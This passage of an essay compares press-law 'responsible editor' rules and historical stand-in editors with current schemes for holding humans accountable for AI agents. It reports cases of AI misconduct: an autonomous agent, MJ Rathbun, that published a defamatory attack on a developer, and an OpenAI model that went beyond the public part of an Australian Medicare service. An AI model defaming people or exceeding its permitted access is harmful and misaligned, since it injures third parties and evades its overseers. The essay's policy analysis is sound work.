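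Neither article sets a minimum time for examining an output or a maximum number of outputs per person. A regulator might reasonably treat an impossible caseload as a failure to support the person doing the work. Awareness of automation bias is also a modest requirement, because someone can know about the bias and still rely too much on the system when tired.

An amendment to the EU AI Act postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

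### The Linux kernel's signature

Contributors to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, had to put their names on their changes before AI agents appeared. Anyone who submits a change adds a "Signed-off-by" line with their name and e-mail address. By doing so they certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they have the right to contribute the code under an open-source licence.

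The Linux kernel's guidance, *AI Coding Assistants*, forbids AI agents to add a Signed-off-by line, because only a human can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The human who submits the code must review everything the AI wrote, check that it complies with the licence, sign it and take full responsibility for it. The rule came out of the project's 2025 Maintainers Summit. *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (It's FOSS, 2026) reports that the developer Sasha Levin pushed for a documented consensus at the summit, and that participants treated human accountability for patches as non-negotiable. Levin promised to write the policy down but did not commit to enforcing it.

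The certificate covers the right to contribute code, which someone can truthfully certify without knowing whether the code works. Under the AI guidance, signing therefore means more than it used to. A maintainer can't tell from the signature on a patch whether the person spent an afternoon on it or ten seconds.

The guidance partly makes up for this by requiring evidence that others can check. When an AI assistant finds a bug that isn't trivial, it must try to write a program that triggers the bug, and stop if the bug turns out not to be real. It must then write a fix, build it and verify it, drop any fix that fails, and state plainly what it could not build or test. It may never send anything itself. These rules exist because, according to the guidance, maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes. A human who receives a bug report with a working demonstration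 has to take much less on trust, so this requirement may improve the review as much as the signature does.

The project also asks contributors to disclose that they used AI, and at first they had to name the model. In July 2026, Brauner (2026) shortened the disclosure in *coding-assistants* to "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model), because naming the product gave software companies free advertising and gave maintainers little useful information. This fits a system that holds only the human responsible, but it would make it harder to trace a recurring fault to the company that built the model. Brauner's own patch is an example of how the project names people. It lists its author, three reviewers and Jonathan Corbet, the maintainer who signed off on it after them.

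Kernel signers have most of what a responsible editor needs. They can hold a patch back for as long as they like, and nobody makes them submit 300 a day. But the project has no court to penalize a careless signer. Other developers can reject the signer's patches and stop trusting that person, which matters a great deal to someone whose career depends on the project but hardly at all to a stranger with a new e-mail address.

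### Singapore divides the work

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is guidance for organisations from Singapore's media and digital regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). In the January version, IMDA wrote that both the organisations that deploy agents and the humans who oversee those agents remain accountable. It revised the framework in May after more than 60 companies commented.

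IMDA suggests dividing duties among four groups. Leaders decide what agents may be used for, product teams build and test them, security teams protect them, and users follow the rules and report problems. One example is a system at the accounting firm PwC that drafts research sections for internal reports. One person, the use case owner, is accountable for responsible use and for ensuring suitable human oversight. A risk team advises on controls, a technical team builds and monitors the system, and specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it.

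If a false figure gets through at PwC, the specialist should have caught it, and the owner should have made sure that the specialist could. This arrangement seems better than a list of teams because an investigator has a person to start with. But other organisations don't have to appoint an owner. The January framework even allowed them to tie an agent's identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. If they chose a supervising agent, anyone who wanted an explanation would have to trace that agent's owner as well.

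The IMDA framework is more practical than the EU Act about how humans should check agents. IMDA acknowledges that continuous human oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale, so it wants organisations to choose the points at which an agent must stop and ask for approval. These include payments, permanent deletions, messages to other people and unusual actions, such as a delivery route twice as long as the median. Requests for approval should be short and make the risk clear. For high-risk actions, the organisation can require a written justification from the human. If no supervisor is reachable, the system should refuse the action by default.

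Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy can read files without permission but must ask before editing them. Approval to edit lasts for one session. Approval to run a type of command can last for the whole project, although CodeBuddy asks again if a later command looks suspicious. This spares the programmer many interruptions, but it also means they have approved commands they have never seen and rely on the software to detect the dangerous ones.

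IMDA also proposes that organisations investigate when reviewers rarely reject or change anything, or answer very quickly, since this may indicate rubber-stamping. These signs are useful, but a low rejection rate is harder to interpret when the agent makes few errors. If a reviewer handles 300 proposals a day and the agent gets 2% of them wrong, a perfect reviewer rejects six a day and someone who never reads them rejects none, so the difference shows within hours. If the agent gets only one proposal in a thousand wrong, the perfect reviewer rejects about one every three days, and a week without rejections is only weak evidence of carelessness. To find out sooner, the organisation would have to insert deliberate errors into the proposals.

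Singapore's framework describes what a well-run company might do. It contains no binding rules, and companies face no penalty under it for ignoring it.

### Britain's identifiable person

The UK government's policy paper *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (July 2022) proposed that an identified or identifiable legal person must always be accountable and legally liable for what AI produces. The paper used "legal person" to include companies as well as human beings.

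Being "identifiable" is a much weaker requirement than being named on a masthead. Investigators only need to be able to work out afterwards who was in charge. Nobody has to accept the role beforehand, so nobody has a new reason to read the agent's output more carefully. A web host or payment company may be able to identify the operator of an anonymous agent even when the victim cannot. In its 2023 white paper, the government kept accountability as a general principle for regulators but thought it too soon to decide on liability for AI.

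### An agent whose operator would not look

The matplotlib affair is a test case for these rules. MJ Rathbun's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February 2026 and called the agent a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

The operator's statement, published on The Shamblog, describes very little supervision. The operator had told the agent to find bugs in scientific software, fix them, submit the fixes and manage its own reminders. They had also told it to keep a blog so that they could read about its work there instead of getting messages, which meant they could learn about a bad post only after it was public. When the agent reported comments on its code, they usually told it to answer without asking them. They wrote that they had not ordered the attack on Shambaugh or reviewed it beforehand. When the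 agent reported the angry reactions, they replied only "you should act more professional". They left it running for six days after the attack and did not explain why.

A file written in plain English set the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God", encouraged strong opinions and included the instruction "Don't stand down". It also had instructions not to be offensive or leak private information. The agent could edit the file itself, and the operator didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack on its own, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. These are his own estimates, and he was the target, but he gives evidence both for and against the explanation he favours. He notes, for example, that the operator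 can't be verified and had reason to play down their own part.

By the operator's own account, they met both conditions that press law attaches to the role of editor. They could have stopped the agent at any moment, and they could have read its posts before publication, because one person can easily keep up with one blog, but they didn't read them. A rule like Sweden's, which treats the editor as knowing the content, would have made their ignorance irrelevant. Singapore's checkpoint for outgoing messages would have held the post until they had seen it.

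Neither rule would have revealed who the operator was. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and background but didn't share them, because he didn't want a witch hunt. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive. The operator suffered no public consequence under their own name. The EU's rules might not have applied to them either. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, which could well include a hobbyist's experiment. Finland similarly exempts private individuals' websites from having a responsible editor. Providers have the duty to make agents reveal whom they act for, but a user who installs free software on their own machine can change its instructions.

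### A known company that took 84 days

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model researching the cost of public healthcare got into parts of a statistics service run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Part of the service is public, but the government says the model went beyond that part. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the model had accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the model had also written files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in September. Neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that the model had accessed anyone's personal records.

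Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reconstructs the timeline of the incident from press reports and OpenAI's own account. The difficulty was that Australia didn't know anything had happened; no one had to search for the responsible company. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August while reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs after another incident. On 10 September it emailed five paragraphs to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare. Staff checked that inbox once a day and read the message on 11 September. They told the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity agency, on 15 September, and first contacted OpenAI for details a week after that.

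OpenAI said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, but had wanted to finish investigating so it could give the agencies a detailed account. Albanese was blunter, as Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*.

OpenAI took about 58 of the 84 days to notice what its agent had done, and another 26 or so to tell anyone in Australia. A designated human who only received complaints could not have shortened the first period, because nobody had complained, but someone required to check the agent's logs every week might have shortened it a great deal. For the second period, the useful rule would be a deadline for telling the victim, with one named person to send the warning and another to receive it, so that it doesn't sit in a general inbox.

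Press law is of little help here. A person defamed by a newspaper can read the article and find out from the masthead whom to sue, but an agent can do harm on a server where the victim may never look. Any rule that applies the responsible editor model to agents would also need a duty to notify victims, which newspaper editors never needed.

### Making companies liable instead

Some lawyers would make the deploying company answer for its agents instead of naming a human. Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue for this in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Many legal rules depend on what somebody intended or knew. An AI program has no intentions that a court could examine, so a company that replaced an employee with a program might escape a rule that would have applied to the employee. Ayres and Balkin would use objective standards instead. The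 court would ask whether the conduct was reasonable, or treat the program as intending the ordinary consequences of what it did. The people and companies that design, deploy or use the program would then answer for the result.

This approach avoids the problem that an AI author creates for the Italian and Finnish press rules, because a court wouldn't need to find an author with a guilty mind. It would ask whether a reasonable person would have published serious accusations against a named individual without checking them. MJ Rathbun's post would fail that test whatever the operator intended.

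Another argument for company liability is that companies decide how many agents to run, what access to give them and how many reviewers to hire. A company that is liable for the harm can choose whichever precaution works best, including one that involves no reviewer. Company liability also compensates victims better, except where the deployer is a hobbyist or a shell company with no assets. But it doesn't guarantee that any particular person reads the output, and the Medicare case suggests that even a large, well-known company can leave an agent's conduct unexamined for weeks.

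Shared liability would let the victim pursue several of the companies involved. The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 takes this approach for defective products, including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. When two or more businesses are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and the businesses settle their shares afterwards. The victim therefore doesn't have to work out whether the model, the agent software or another component caused the failure. Each business may still assume that another has done the checking. The directive would not have helped Shambaugh, because it covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not harm to reputation. It also exempts free software supplied outside a commercial activity.

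A third approach targets the developer. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). This approach fits the Medicare incident well, since OpenAI both built and ran the model. It is harder to apply to MJ Rathbun, whose operator switched between models from several companies so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. A court would have to find out which model wrote the post, then decide whether its developer should answer for a personality file the developer had never seen. Developer liability makes most sense where a model goes wrong for many different users, because only the developer can correct the model itself.

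*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, by Leibo and colleagues, raises an objection that applies to all these plans. A rule that traces an agent back to its owner works only if there is an owner to find. Owners may die while their agents keep running, hide, or say they had no control over what the agent did. The paper suggests letting courts act against the agent and its funds, which would not require finding anyone.

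The three difficulties are not equally serious. Press law requires somebody else to take over when an editor is absent, and a legislature could likewise require an agent to stop when its designated human dies and nobody replaces them. The plea about lack of control largely fails under objective standards, because letting an agent publish on the open internet without being able to control it is itself the fault. MJ Rathbun's operator made a similar plea, and it is hard to see why a court should accept it.

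The hardest problem is that operators can hide their identity, which defeats a rule requiring a designated human as easily as it defeats company liability. A person who conceals their identity from a victim will not volunteer it to a register. Any remedy would have to involve businesses that the operator can't do without, such as the companies that sell access to models or host the agent's accounts, which is why Shambaugh has called for duties on platforms. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer needs fewer of these businesses, though they still need somewhere to publish.

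### The schemes compared

Of the schemes that name a human, only the Linux kernel's publishes that person's name, lets them refuse, and expects them to have examined the work. It has no legal penalty. The first row of the table gives Sweden's rule for newspapers for comparison.

| Scheme | Who is named | Who is released | Power to stop | Feasible review | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish press act | One human editor, in public | Everyone else involved | Full, by law | Expected, but hard at large papers | Criminal liability for the editor |
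| EU Article 50(4) | A human, a company or a function, in public | Employees, from the Act's fines | An editor must be able to reject the text, if the publisher relies on editorial control | Must include a fact-check | Fine on the deployer for a missing label |
| EU Article 50(1), as applied to agents | The person the agent acts for | Nobody | Not covered | Not covered | Fine on the provider |
| EU Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027) | Human overseers, not in public | Nobody | Overseers can override and stop the system | Training and support, but no minimum time | Fine on the provider or deployer |
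| Linux kernel | The human who signs, in public | Nobody | The signer can hold the code back | Signers set their own pace | Rejected patches and lost trust |
| Singapore's framework | Teams and overseers, inside the organisation | Nobody | Approval at chosen checkpoints | Fewer and shorter requests, with audits | None |
| UK proposal of 2022 | A human or company, possibly only afterwards | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Left to other law |
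| Ayres and Balkin | No human in advance | Nobody | Up to the company | Up to the company | Mainly damages |
| Shared liability under EU product law | No human in advance | Nobody among the liable businesses | Up to the businesses | Up to the businesses | Damages, in full from any of them |
| Draft SAFE AI Act | No human; the developer is liable | Depends on the final text | Government could block dangerous models | Government evaluators inside companies | Liability for harm to third parties |

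## Historical records of stand-in editors who took the punishment

A law that punishes whoever a newspaper names as its editor gives the paper a reason to name someone it can spare. Some papers named a stand-in to take the punishment while somebody else edited the paper. Germans called the stand-in a *Sitzredakteur*, or "sitting editor", because the job was to sit in prison.

In *Press Censorship*, an article that New Zealand's *Timaru Herald* carried in July 1930, Bryan recalls that newspapers in Japan used to keep a "dummy editor" at the office, whose job was to answer every summons to the police court and go to prison if necessary, so that the real editor could keep working. Bryan thought that without this device some papers would have had no editor much of the time.

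The trick worked because the dummy editor did no work that the paper needed, so the police could jail the person responsible for Monday's issue and Tuesday's would come out as usual. But Bryan gives no names, dates or wages, and tells the story alongside others about papers amusing the public by outwitting the police. The article is decent evidence that the practice was well known, but we can't reliably estimate from it how many papers used dummy editors.

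### What a prison term cost the publisher

Better records exist of what newspapers promised their working editors. The Verein Arbeiterpresse was an association for staff of Germany's Social Democratic and trade union press. Its *Jahrbuch für Partei- und Gewerkschafts-Angestellte* (1910) prints the terms of employment that its members had adopted in 1903. If an editor went to prison because of the job, the paper was to keep paying the full salary and could not give notice. It was also to pay for the editor's own food and occupation in prison, and for recovery leave afterwards. It had to provide a lawyer on request and cover any financial loss from the editor's legal liability, presumably including fines.

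The minimum salary was 1,800 marks a year, so a six-month sentence would cost the paper at least 900 marks in salary, plus food, leave and a temporary replacement. Reporters on the permanent staff were to have the same protection. Even the model contract for publishing and bookshop employees has a clause about prison, which suggests that the association regarded imprisonment as an ordinary risk of the trade.

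These were the association's terms, and individual papers may have offered less. They applied to working editors, so they don't establish what a *Sitzredakteur* earned, but they do show why a publisher might want one. When a working editor went to prison, the paper had to pay a replacement as well, which it didn't have to do for a stand-in.

The terms also show how an employer can weaken a penalty aimed at an individual. An editor who is guaranteed a salary, a job and a paid rest afterwards still loses months of freedom, but the family keeps its income. These protections are humane, but they leave the editor with less reason to hold back a risky article.

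### Why the law put up with it

French law excused neither stand-ins nor real managers, as Gerland explains, so it had little need to tell them apart. A court could convict the named manager without finding out who ran the paper. A stand-in was therefore enough for a government that mainly wanted somebody to answer for each offence.

German officials reasoned similarly. *Pressefreiheit und Verbandsinteresse* (Stöber, 1992), a history of the German press associations in the Weimar Republic (1919 to 1933), says the purpose of the editor's criminal liability was to ensure that the state always had someone to punish, which mattered more than whether that person had made the decision.

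Germany had also removed some of the obstacles to using a stand-in. Some older press laws required editors to accept responsibility for all issues in advance, and some required papers to report the editor's name to the authorities before publication. Saxony dropped advance reporting in 1870, and the imperial law of 1874 did the same. From then on, according to Gerland, the responsible editor was whoever was named on the issue with their knowledge and consent. The name could change with every issue, so a paper could print a stand-in's name on the day it ran a dangerous article and the usual editor's name the next day.

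False naming was an offence, but naming a willing stand-in may not have counted as false. In Gerland's account, a paper had to name the person who had really taken on the liability, and someone who agreed to go to prison for a wage had done so. Stöber describes the offence more broadly, as naming a person who did not do the editor's job. On that reading, naming nearly any stand-in was illegal, but the publisher who appointed one faced only a light penalty.

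Gerland mentions another limit, a penalty for naming someone who completely lacked the mental capacity for the role. Until the Reichsgericht's 1891 ruling, ignorance short of that was no defence, so courts could punish stand-ins for the ignorance that may have led publishers to choose them.

To protect the paper, a German stand-in editor also had to keep quiet about who wrote the article. An editor could avoid a conviction for negligence by naming the author, so a stand-in who went to prison for negligence had turned down a way out. This suggests that stand-ins either believed in the cause or were paid enough to stay silent, though this is an inference from the law, not from records of who took the job.

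Some papers changed the named editor for pettier reasons. The law required the responsible editor to print corrections from people the paper had written about. According to Stöber, a paper that planned to insult somebody could avoid this duty by appointing a different editor for that one issue. If it attacked a mayor on Monday under one editor and went back to its regular editor on Tuesday, the duty to print the mayor's correction would fall on Monday's editor, who no longer ran the paper and so couldn't print it.

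### Members of parliament as stand-ins

Parties in the Weimar Republic named members of parliament as responsible editors. The press law did not bar this, and deputies were immune from prosecution unless their parliament lifted their immunity. At first the Communists were the main users of this gap, and the Nazis later joined them. Contemporaries compared the practice to the *Sitzredakteur*, or sitting editor, but it was more effective at avoiding punishment because sitting editors went to prison.

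Stöber describes how these cases usually failed. A paper printed a defamatory article over a deputy's name, and the prosecutor asked parliament to lift the deputy's immunity. In the early years parliament seldom agreed. Even when it did, the six-month limit for prosecuting a press offence had normally expired before the case could start. The deputy then named the author in court and went free under a clause meant to lead the court to the guilty person. The author also went free, because it was too late to prosecute.

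This is the only version of the practice with anything like a count. Between January and early December 1925, Prussia's justice ministry recorded 43 requests to prosecute members of the Prussian parliament and 30 cases against members of the Reichstag, the national parliament. By 1931, 437 cases were pending, 95% of which concerned Nazis (274) or Communists (141).

The 1925 figures cover requests over eleven months, while the 1931 figure is a backlog, so dividing one by the other would exaggerate the growth. The figures also count cases rather than people, and the Nazi politician Gregor Strasser alone accounted for 35. Some cases may have involved no stand-in, because a deputy could be the genuine editor of a party paper. Still, hundreds of pending cases are much firmer evidence than an anecdote, and they leave little doubt that parties were using immunity systematically.

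Parliament took nine years to respond. Stöber counts five attempts from 1922 onwards. The government proposed a ban on immune editors in November 1926, but the bill sat in a Reichstag committee for two years and lapsed when the Reichstag was dissolved. The journalists' association supported a ban, partly because it was campaigning to stop courts from forcing editors to testify and thought the abuse of immunity hurt its case. The publishers' association showed little interest.

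The Nazis' success changed the politics of the issue. In the 1931 debate, the Social Democrat Wilhelm Dittmann listed about 300 cases and called the Communists beginners compared with the Nazis. The ban took effect on 1 March 1931. It barred people from serving as responsible editor if the law shielded them from prosecution or if prosecutors needed special permission to charge them.

The publishers' trade paper judged early in 1933 that the ban had achieved its purpose. It may well have, since a prosecutor could now see from the masthead whether a paper was breaking the rule. But the radical parties partly evaded the ban by not stating clearly who the responsible publisher was. One lawyer had also warned that a publisher who sat in parliament could appoint an immune editor and escape the penalty through his own immunity. Kurt Häntzschel, a press law expert at the interior ministry, asked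 in December 1931 for heavy fines on publishers who named false editors, so the light penalty evidently still bothered officials nine months after the ban.

### Signatures, deposits and the real editor

Governments had earlier tried other remedies, including making writers sign their work. A French law of July 1850 (1851.fr, *loi 16 juillet 1850 presse*, 2020) required authors to sign every article of political, philosophical or religious discussion. If the signature was false, the signer, the true author and the paper's responsible editor each faced a fine of 1,000 francs and six months in prison.

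The rule was a weaker defence against stand-ins than it looks. A paper that hid a writer behind a borrowed name could lose three people at once, but leaving an article unsigned cost only 500 francs for a first offence and 1,000 for a repeat, with no prison term. A paper that could afford the fine would have done better to print no name than a false one. The rule also dealt only with false authors, so it did nothing about a manager who signed the paper honestly and had no influence over it.

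Another remedy was a deposit. Bryan reports that Japanese newspapers had to leave a considerable sum with the government, without interest. The police deducted fines from it, and the paper had to top it up when it ran out. An editor could contest a fine in court but seldom did, because a case would probably cost more than it recovered.

A deposit makes the choice of editor less important because the money belongs to the paper, so a penalty can be collected even if the named editor cannot pay. The deposit does not by itself make anyone read an article before publication, but a publisher who keeps losing money has a reason to hire someone who will.

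By 1930, according to Bryan, the dummy editor no longer worked satisfactorily and the real editor had to answer to the police. The article doesn't explain why, but the deposit may have helped, or the police may have started asking for the person in charge. Holding the real editor responsible ended this form of evasion but encouraged another. Papers sent doubtful articles to the police censor, then printed what was left with triangles, circles and dots in place of the deleted words. Editors used different signs for different subjects, so regular readers learned to guess what was missing, and the marks attracted so much attention that they raised sales.

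By contrast, France's press law of 1881, as reproduced in Project Gutenberg's *Loi du 29 juillet 1881 sur la Liberté de la Presse*, abolished the deposit but still required a manager. Its eligibility rules could not keep out a stand-in, because a poor but respectable French adult willing to go to prison met every condition.

The most promising remedy was a draft German press act that never became law. A commission of officials and press representatives worked on it from 1929, and Stöber reports that the commission was determined to prevent a return of the *Sitzredakteur*. The draft would have given the responsible editor an explicit duty to check the content for criminal offences and stopped papers from switching editors to avoid corrections. If a paper had not properly appointed a responsible editor, the editor-in-chief or the publisher would have counted as one.

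That last rule, like Sweden's rule that the owner is liable for an editor appointed for appearance's sake, would remove the reason to pay a stand-in, because liability would return to whoever made the sham appointment. It was never tested in Germany. Wilhelm Frick, the Nazi interior minister, took the job away from Häntzschel on 7 February 1933, shortly before the draft was complete.

### Editors who went to prison for their own papers

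Many named editors really did edit their papers. In 1875 the Japanese government issued a newspaper ordinance and a libel law to silence its critics, and courts convicted dozens of journalists under them. *民権派記者たちの投獄記録*, Joos's study of prison accounts from the early Meiji era, follows three of these journalists, who served time in Tokyo in 1876.

Narushima Ryūhoku ran the newspaper *Chōya shinbun* and wrote its best-known column. He mocked two officials behind the press laws, Inoue Kowashi and Ozaki Saburō, by swapping their given names. When questioned in court, he said he had meant two other men, from Fukuoka, who were probably dead. He eventually confessed and received four months and a fine of 100 yen, half his starting monthly salary at the paper. Suehiro Tetchō, the paper's chief editor, received eight months. He had already served two months of house confinement in 1875 for printing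 a reader's contribution in another newspaper's editorial column. Ueki Emori, a 21-year-old contributor, spent two months in prison for a single article.

Ueki listed about 25 prisoners in the ten cells of his block and described them all as writers. A few may have been editors in name only, but the list shows that in the spring of 1876 the authorities were catching a number of people who actually wrote for and ran the newspapers.

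Confinement didn't always stop them from working. Suehiro kept writing for newspapers while confined to his house. In prison, Narushima got hold of ink and made a comic newspaper by hand on coarse paper, with notices that included advice on using the chamber pot without spilling it. He slipped the newspaper into other cells on his way to empty the pot.

These accounts are vivid, but entertainers and campaigners wrote them. Narushima wrote on his release that he had confessed because a legendary prince told him to in a dream. Eighteen years later, Suehiro gave a different reason. The judge had put both men in the remand prison for a day, then threatened to keep them there for the whole investigation, which could last more than a year. Suehiro's version is easier to believe. Since the main witnesses disagreed this much about their own case, anecdotes about unnamed dummy editors deserve at least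 as much caution.

Narushima's later career shows that an editor can also lose his title and keep his influence. In 1878 *Chōya shinbun* printed statements by the assassins of Ōkubo Toshimichi, a leading member of the government, and Narushima had to resign as president to take responsibility. Fraleigh (2009) recounts in *The Fire Guard and the Hired Bard* that Narushima announced he was glad to be rid of the troublesome post and would now serve as the paper's "Fire Guard", making sure that no fires broke out on the premises. Despite this public punishment, his columns continued without a break until he died in 1884.

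### Free speech and organised slander

Under laws like Japan's, a dummy editor who kept a critical paper going did its readers a service. Bryan knew of an editor whom the police fined because his paper had printed the word "Bolshevism" in a short quotation from an American newspaper. They told him he had no reason to complain, since he had sold nearly the whole edition before they confiscated it. Making such an editor more accountable would only have made the paper more obedient. In Germany, prosecutors after 1890 charged editors from the Social Democratic movement with insulting the monarch. Furkert, Bochmann and Janke (2021) compare the use of this offence against the opposition with its use in present-day Thailand.

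The same device served the Nazis just as well. A 1927 letter to the Prussian justice minister called immunity a licence for planned defamation, and Dittmann said the Nazis wanted their deputies to be free to insult and abuse people. Their victims had no remedy against the author or the editor. So whether a stand-in protects free speech depends on the law the paper is evading, and the arrangement can be used to evade just laws as well as unjust ones.

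This makes the history an uncertain guide to AI agents. The loan-servicing agent that froze borrowers' accounts and the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh harmed private people, so a company that hired a stand-in to answer for such an agent could hardly claim to be defending anyone's liberty against a government trying to silence them.

Companies would also have to recruit stand-ins differently. Before his first prison sentence, Suehiro told friends at a party on a river boat that he was going to prison to rouse the nation, and the writer Fukuzawa Yukichi sent him several dozen bottles of beer. Suehiro and Ueki both became members of parliament. Taking the blame for a wrongly frozen account is unlikely to help anyone win an election, so a company would have to recruit people who needed the money or did not understand the risk. Unlike a prison sentence, a fine is easy for an employer to cover,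 so finding such people might not be hard if a fine were the only penalty.

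## Court and regulator records of responsible editors today

Swedish law is harsher on responsible editors than Italian or Finnish law, because it treats them as knowing everything they publish, but prosecutors seldom charge them with defamation. Only the Chancellor of Justice, a senior state lawyer, may bring a public prosecution for a press offence, as Nordin explains. The three or four Chancellors before Mari Heidenborg, the Chancellor in 2019, brought few defamation cases, according to *Underrättelser och yttrandefriheten*, a memo Nils Funcke wrote that March for the magazine publishers' association, Sveriges Tidskrifter.

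A person who feels defamed normally has to prosecute the editor privately. The criminal code used to let public prosecutors step in only for "special reasons". The Swedish Government's *Några ändringar på tryck- och yttrandefrihetens område* (2013) proposed dropping that test so that the Chancellor could help individuals more often. Six years later, Funcke wrote that Chancellors still took up individuals' cases extremely rarely.

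The jury is another obstacle. Sweden has used nine-member juries in press cases since 1815 and uses them for nothing else. Six jurors must find against the editor, and no judge can overrule an acquittal, according to the encyclopedia article *Judicial system of Sweden*. Four votes to acquit therefore end a case. Under the constitution, anyone who judges a press case should also acquit when in doubt. A Chancellor who expects a close vote has good reason not to prosecute, and a private individual, who has to build the case without the state's help, has even more.

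### Old articles and new editors

In March 2006 the daily *Dagens Nyheter* reported, in print and on its website, that the founder of a company had been involved in three bankruptcies. By 2013 the time limit for prosecuting over the printed version, six months from publication, had passed. The founder therefore prosecuted the current responsible editor over the web version, although she had not held the post in 2006. The Supreme Court held that she was responsible for everything on the site during her time as editor, including what her predecessors had put there, a liability Swedes came to call *arvssynd* (original sin).

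Swedish law treats an online offence as continuing for as long as the text is available, so the six-month limitation period starts only when somebody removes it. Newspapers now seldom remove anything, so the liability seldom ends. *Ändrade mediegrundlagar* (2017), a government bill to amend the media laws, describes the risk that a new editor assumes as almost impossible to survey.

Since 1 January 2019, editors have been able to avoid liability for material that has been online for more than a year by removing it within two weeks of receiving a notice. The Chancellor or the injured person can send the notice, which identifies the passage and explains in detail why it may be criminal. An editor who keeps the passage online stays liable and can face prosecution. If a victim goes to court without sending a notice, the two weeks run from the day the summons arrives. The victim can still claim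 damages from the media company for ten years after the removal, so the rule protects the editor much more than the owner.

The Chancellor of Justice opposed the change, arguing that the old rule had caused no problems worth mentioning. Broadcasters and publishers thought the change did too little. Most of them wanted the time limit to run from publication, preferably for six months, as it does for print. The government refused, partly because it is often hard to prove when a text first appeared online and because a web article can go on harming someone for years. But the government also thought criminal liability without limit in time or extent was hard to defend.

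Nobody can vouch for an archive they have never read, and the new rule allows for this, except for the most recent year. A paper with *Expressen*'s 450 online items a day publishes about 164,000 a year. At one minute per item, a new editor would need 342 eight-hour days to read the past year's output, and by then the paper would have published nearly another year's worth. Funcke makes the same complaint about papers with several hundred articles a day, and adds that many editors now answer for three or more titles.

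Funcke raises other objections in his memo for Sveriges Tidskrifter. An editor who has held the post for five years can escape liability for articles they personally approved, provided these are more than a year old. An editor who removes a bad article before any notice arrives can still face prosecution for the next six months, while one who leaves it up gets a chance to escape. This second result is perverse because it penalises the more careful editor. The Swedish Bar Association also worried that editors might delete lawful articles to save money or trouble. The Swedish Government thought this risk small, because editors make difficult decisions all the time and the notice has to give them something to assess. But the critics are probably right that editors have an incentive to delete, since deleting an old article costs a paper very little and defending it in court may cost a lot.

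Under the Swedish compromise, someone who answers for an AI agent would read less in advance and react quickly to specific complaints. That could work for blog posts, which stay visible and which the operator can take down. It would not help with a payment that has already gone through or an intrusion that the victim has not noticed.

### One false story in sixteen newspapers

The Chancellor used the notice procedure in two matters in its first ten weeks. One concerned 98 items on Nordfront, the website of a neo-Nazi organisation. Most were short reports of members handing out leaflets or putting up stickers, some with pictures of Hitler. Courts had already ruled that most of the items were criminal agitation against a population group, but the editor had left them online.

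The other case began with a report by the news agency TT that a bus driver had shown schoolchildren a pornographic film. The film was actually a romantic one, and the driver was cleared of suspicion. The industry-run press council censured four newspapers for printing the story. The Chancellor opened a criminal investigation into 16 and sent notices to five. Most of the 16 removed the article, and a few kept a modified version.

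All 16 papers printed the story, although each had a named person who would answer for it in court. The editors, or their staff, presumably trusted the agency. A deployer's staff might trust a well-known AI model in the same way, and then one fault in the model would get past many designated humans at once. The case is some evidence against the idea that personal liability makes people check what a usually reliable supplier sends them. It doesn't prove that named editors are useless as checkers, because papers that looked into the story and dropped it never came to the Chancellor's attention.

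The affair also shows how little a count of convictions reveals. When Funcke wrote his memo, the investigations had only just begun and there were no convictions, but the press council had already censured four papers and most of the editors had taken the story down. Some may have acted because they feared prosecution, others because of the press council or because the story was wrong. A count of convictions would miss both these corrections and the reasons for them.

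A low number of prosecutions can also mean that nobody is enforcing the law. The three Swedish newspapers that estimated their daily output together publish about 332,000 items a year. If prosecutors brought three cases a year against them and one item in 100,000 were criminal, they would have caught all of the roughly three offences. If one item in 10,000 were criminal, there would be about 33 offences a year, and the same three cases would have missed nine out of ten.

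In Sweden, restrictive Chancellors and the six-vote rule for juries both keep the number of convictions down, regardless of how carefully editors read. A low Swedish conviction rate is therefore not evidence that having a responsible editor works, or that the post is a formality. Finding out which is true would require checking a random sample of published articles, whether or not anybody had complained about them.

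### Naming an editor to escape privacy law

Swedish newspapers have constitutional protection automatically. Other websites can get it by applying for a publication certificate, which requires them to name a responsible editor. As with newspapers, the state may not then censor the site, and the editor is responsible for what it publishes.

Several companies have used certificates to run people-search databases. *Den stora databasdrabbningen* (Otto, 2024), a law thesis at Lund University, describes how firms such as Lexbase, Mrkoll, Verifiera and Hitta.se built them. Swedish courts and agencies must normally release official documents to anyone who asks. The companies collect these documents in bulk and make the contents searchable by name, so a user can look up a person's income, property, family circumstances or criminal cases, sometimes for a fee.

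The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) normally gives people some control over such data, including the right to have certain information deleted. The companies believe that their certificates exempt them, and that they therefore have no legal duty to delete anything on request or even to tell people how they handle their data. Otto cites government inquiries that found criminals could use the databases to select and map victims, and others could use them to find and pressure public employees.

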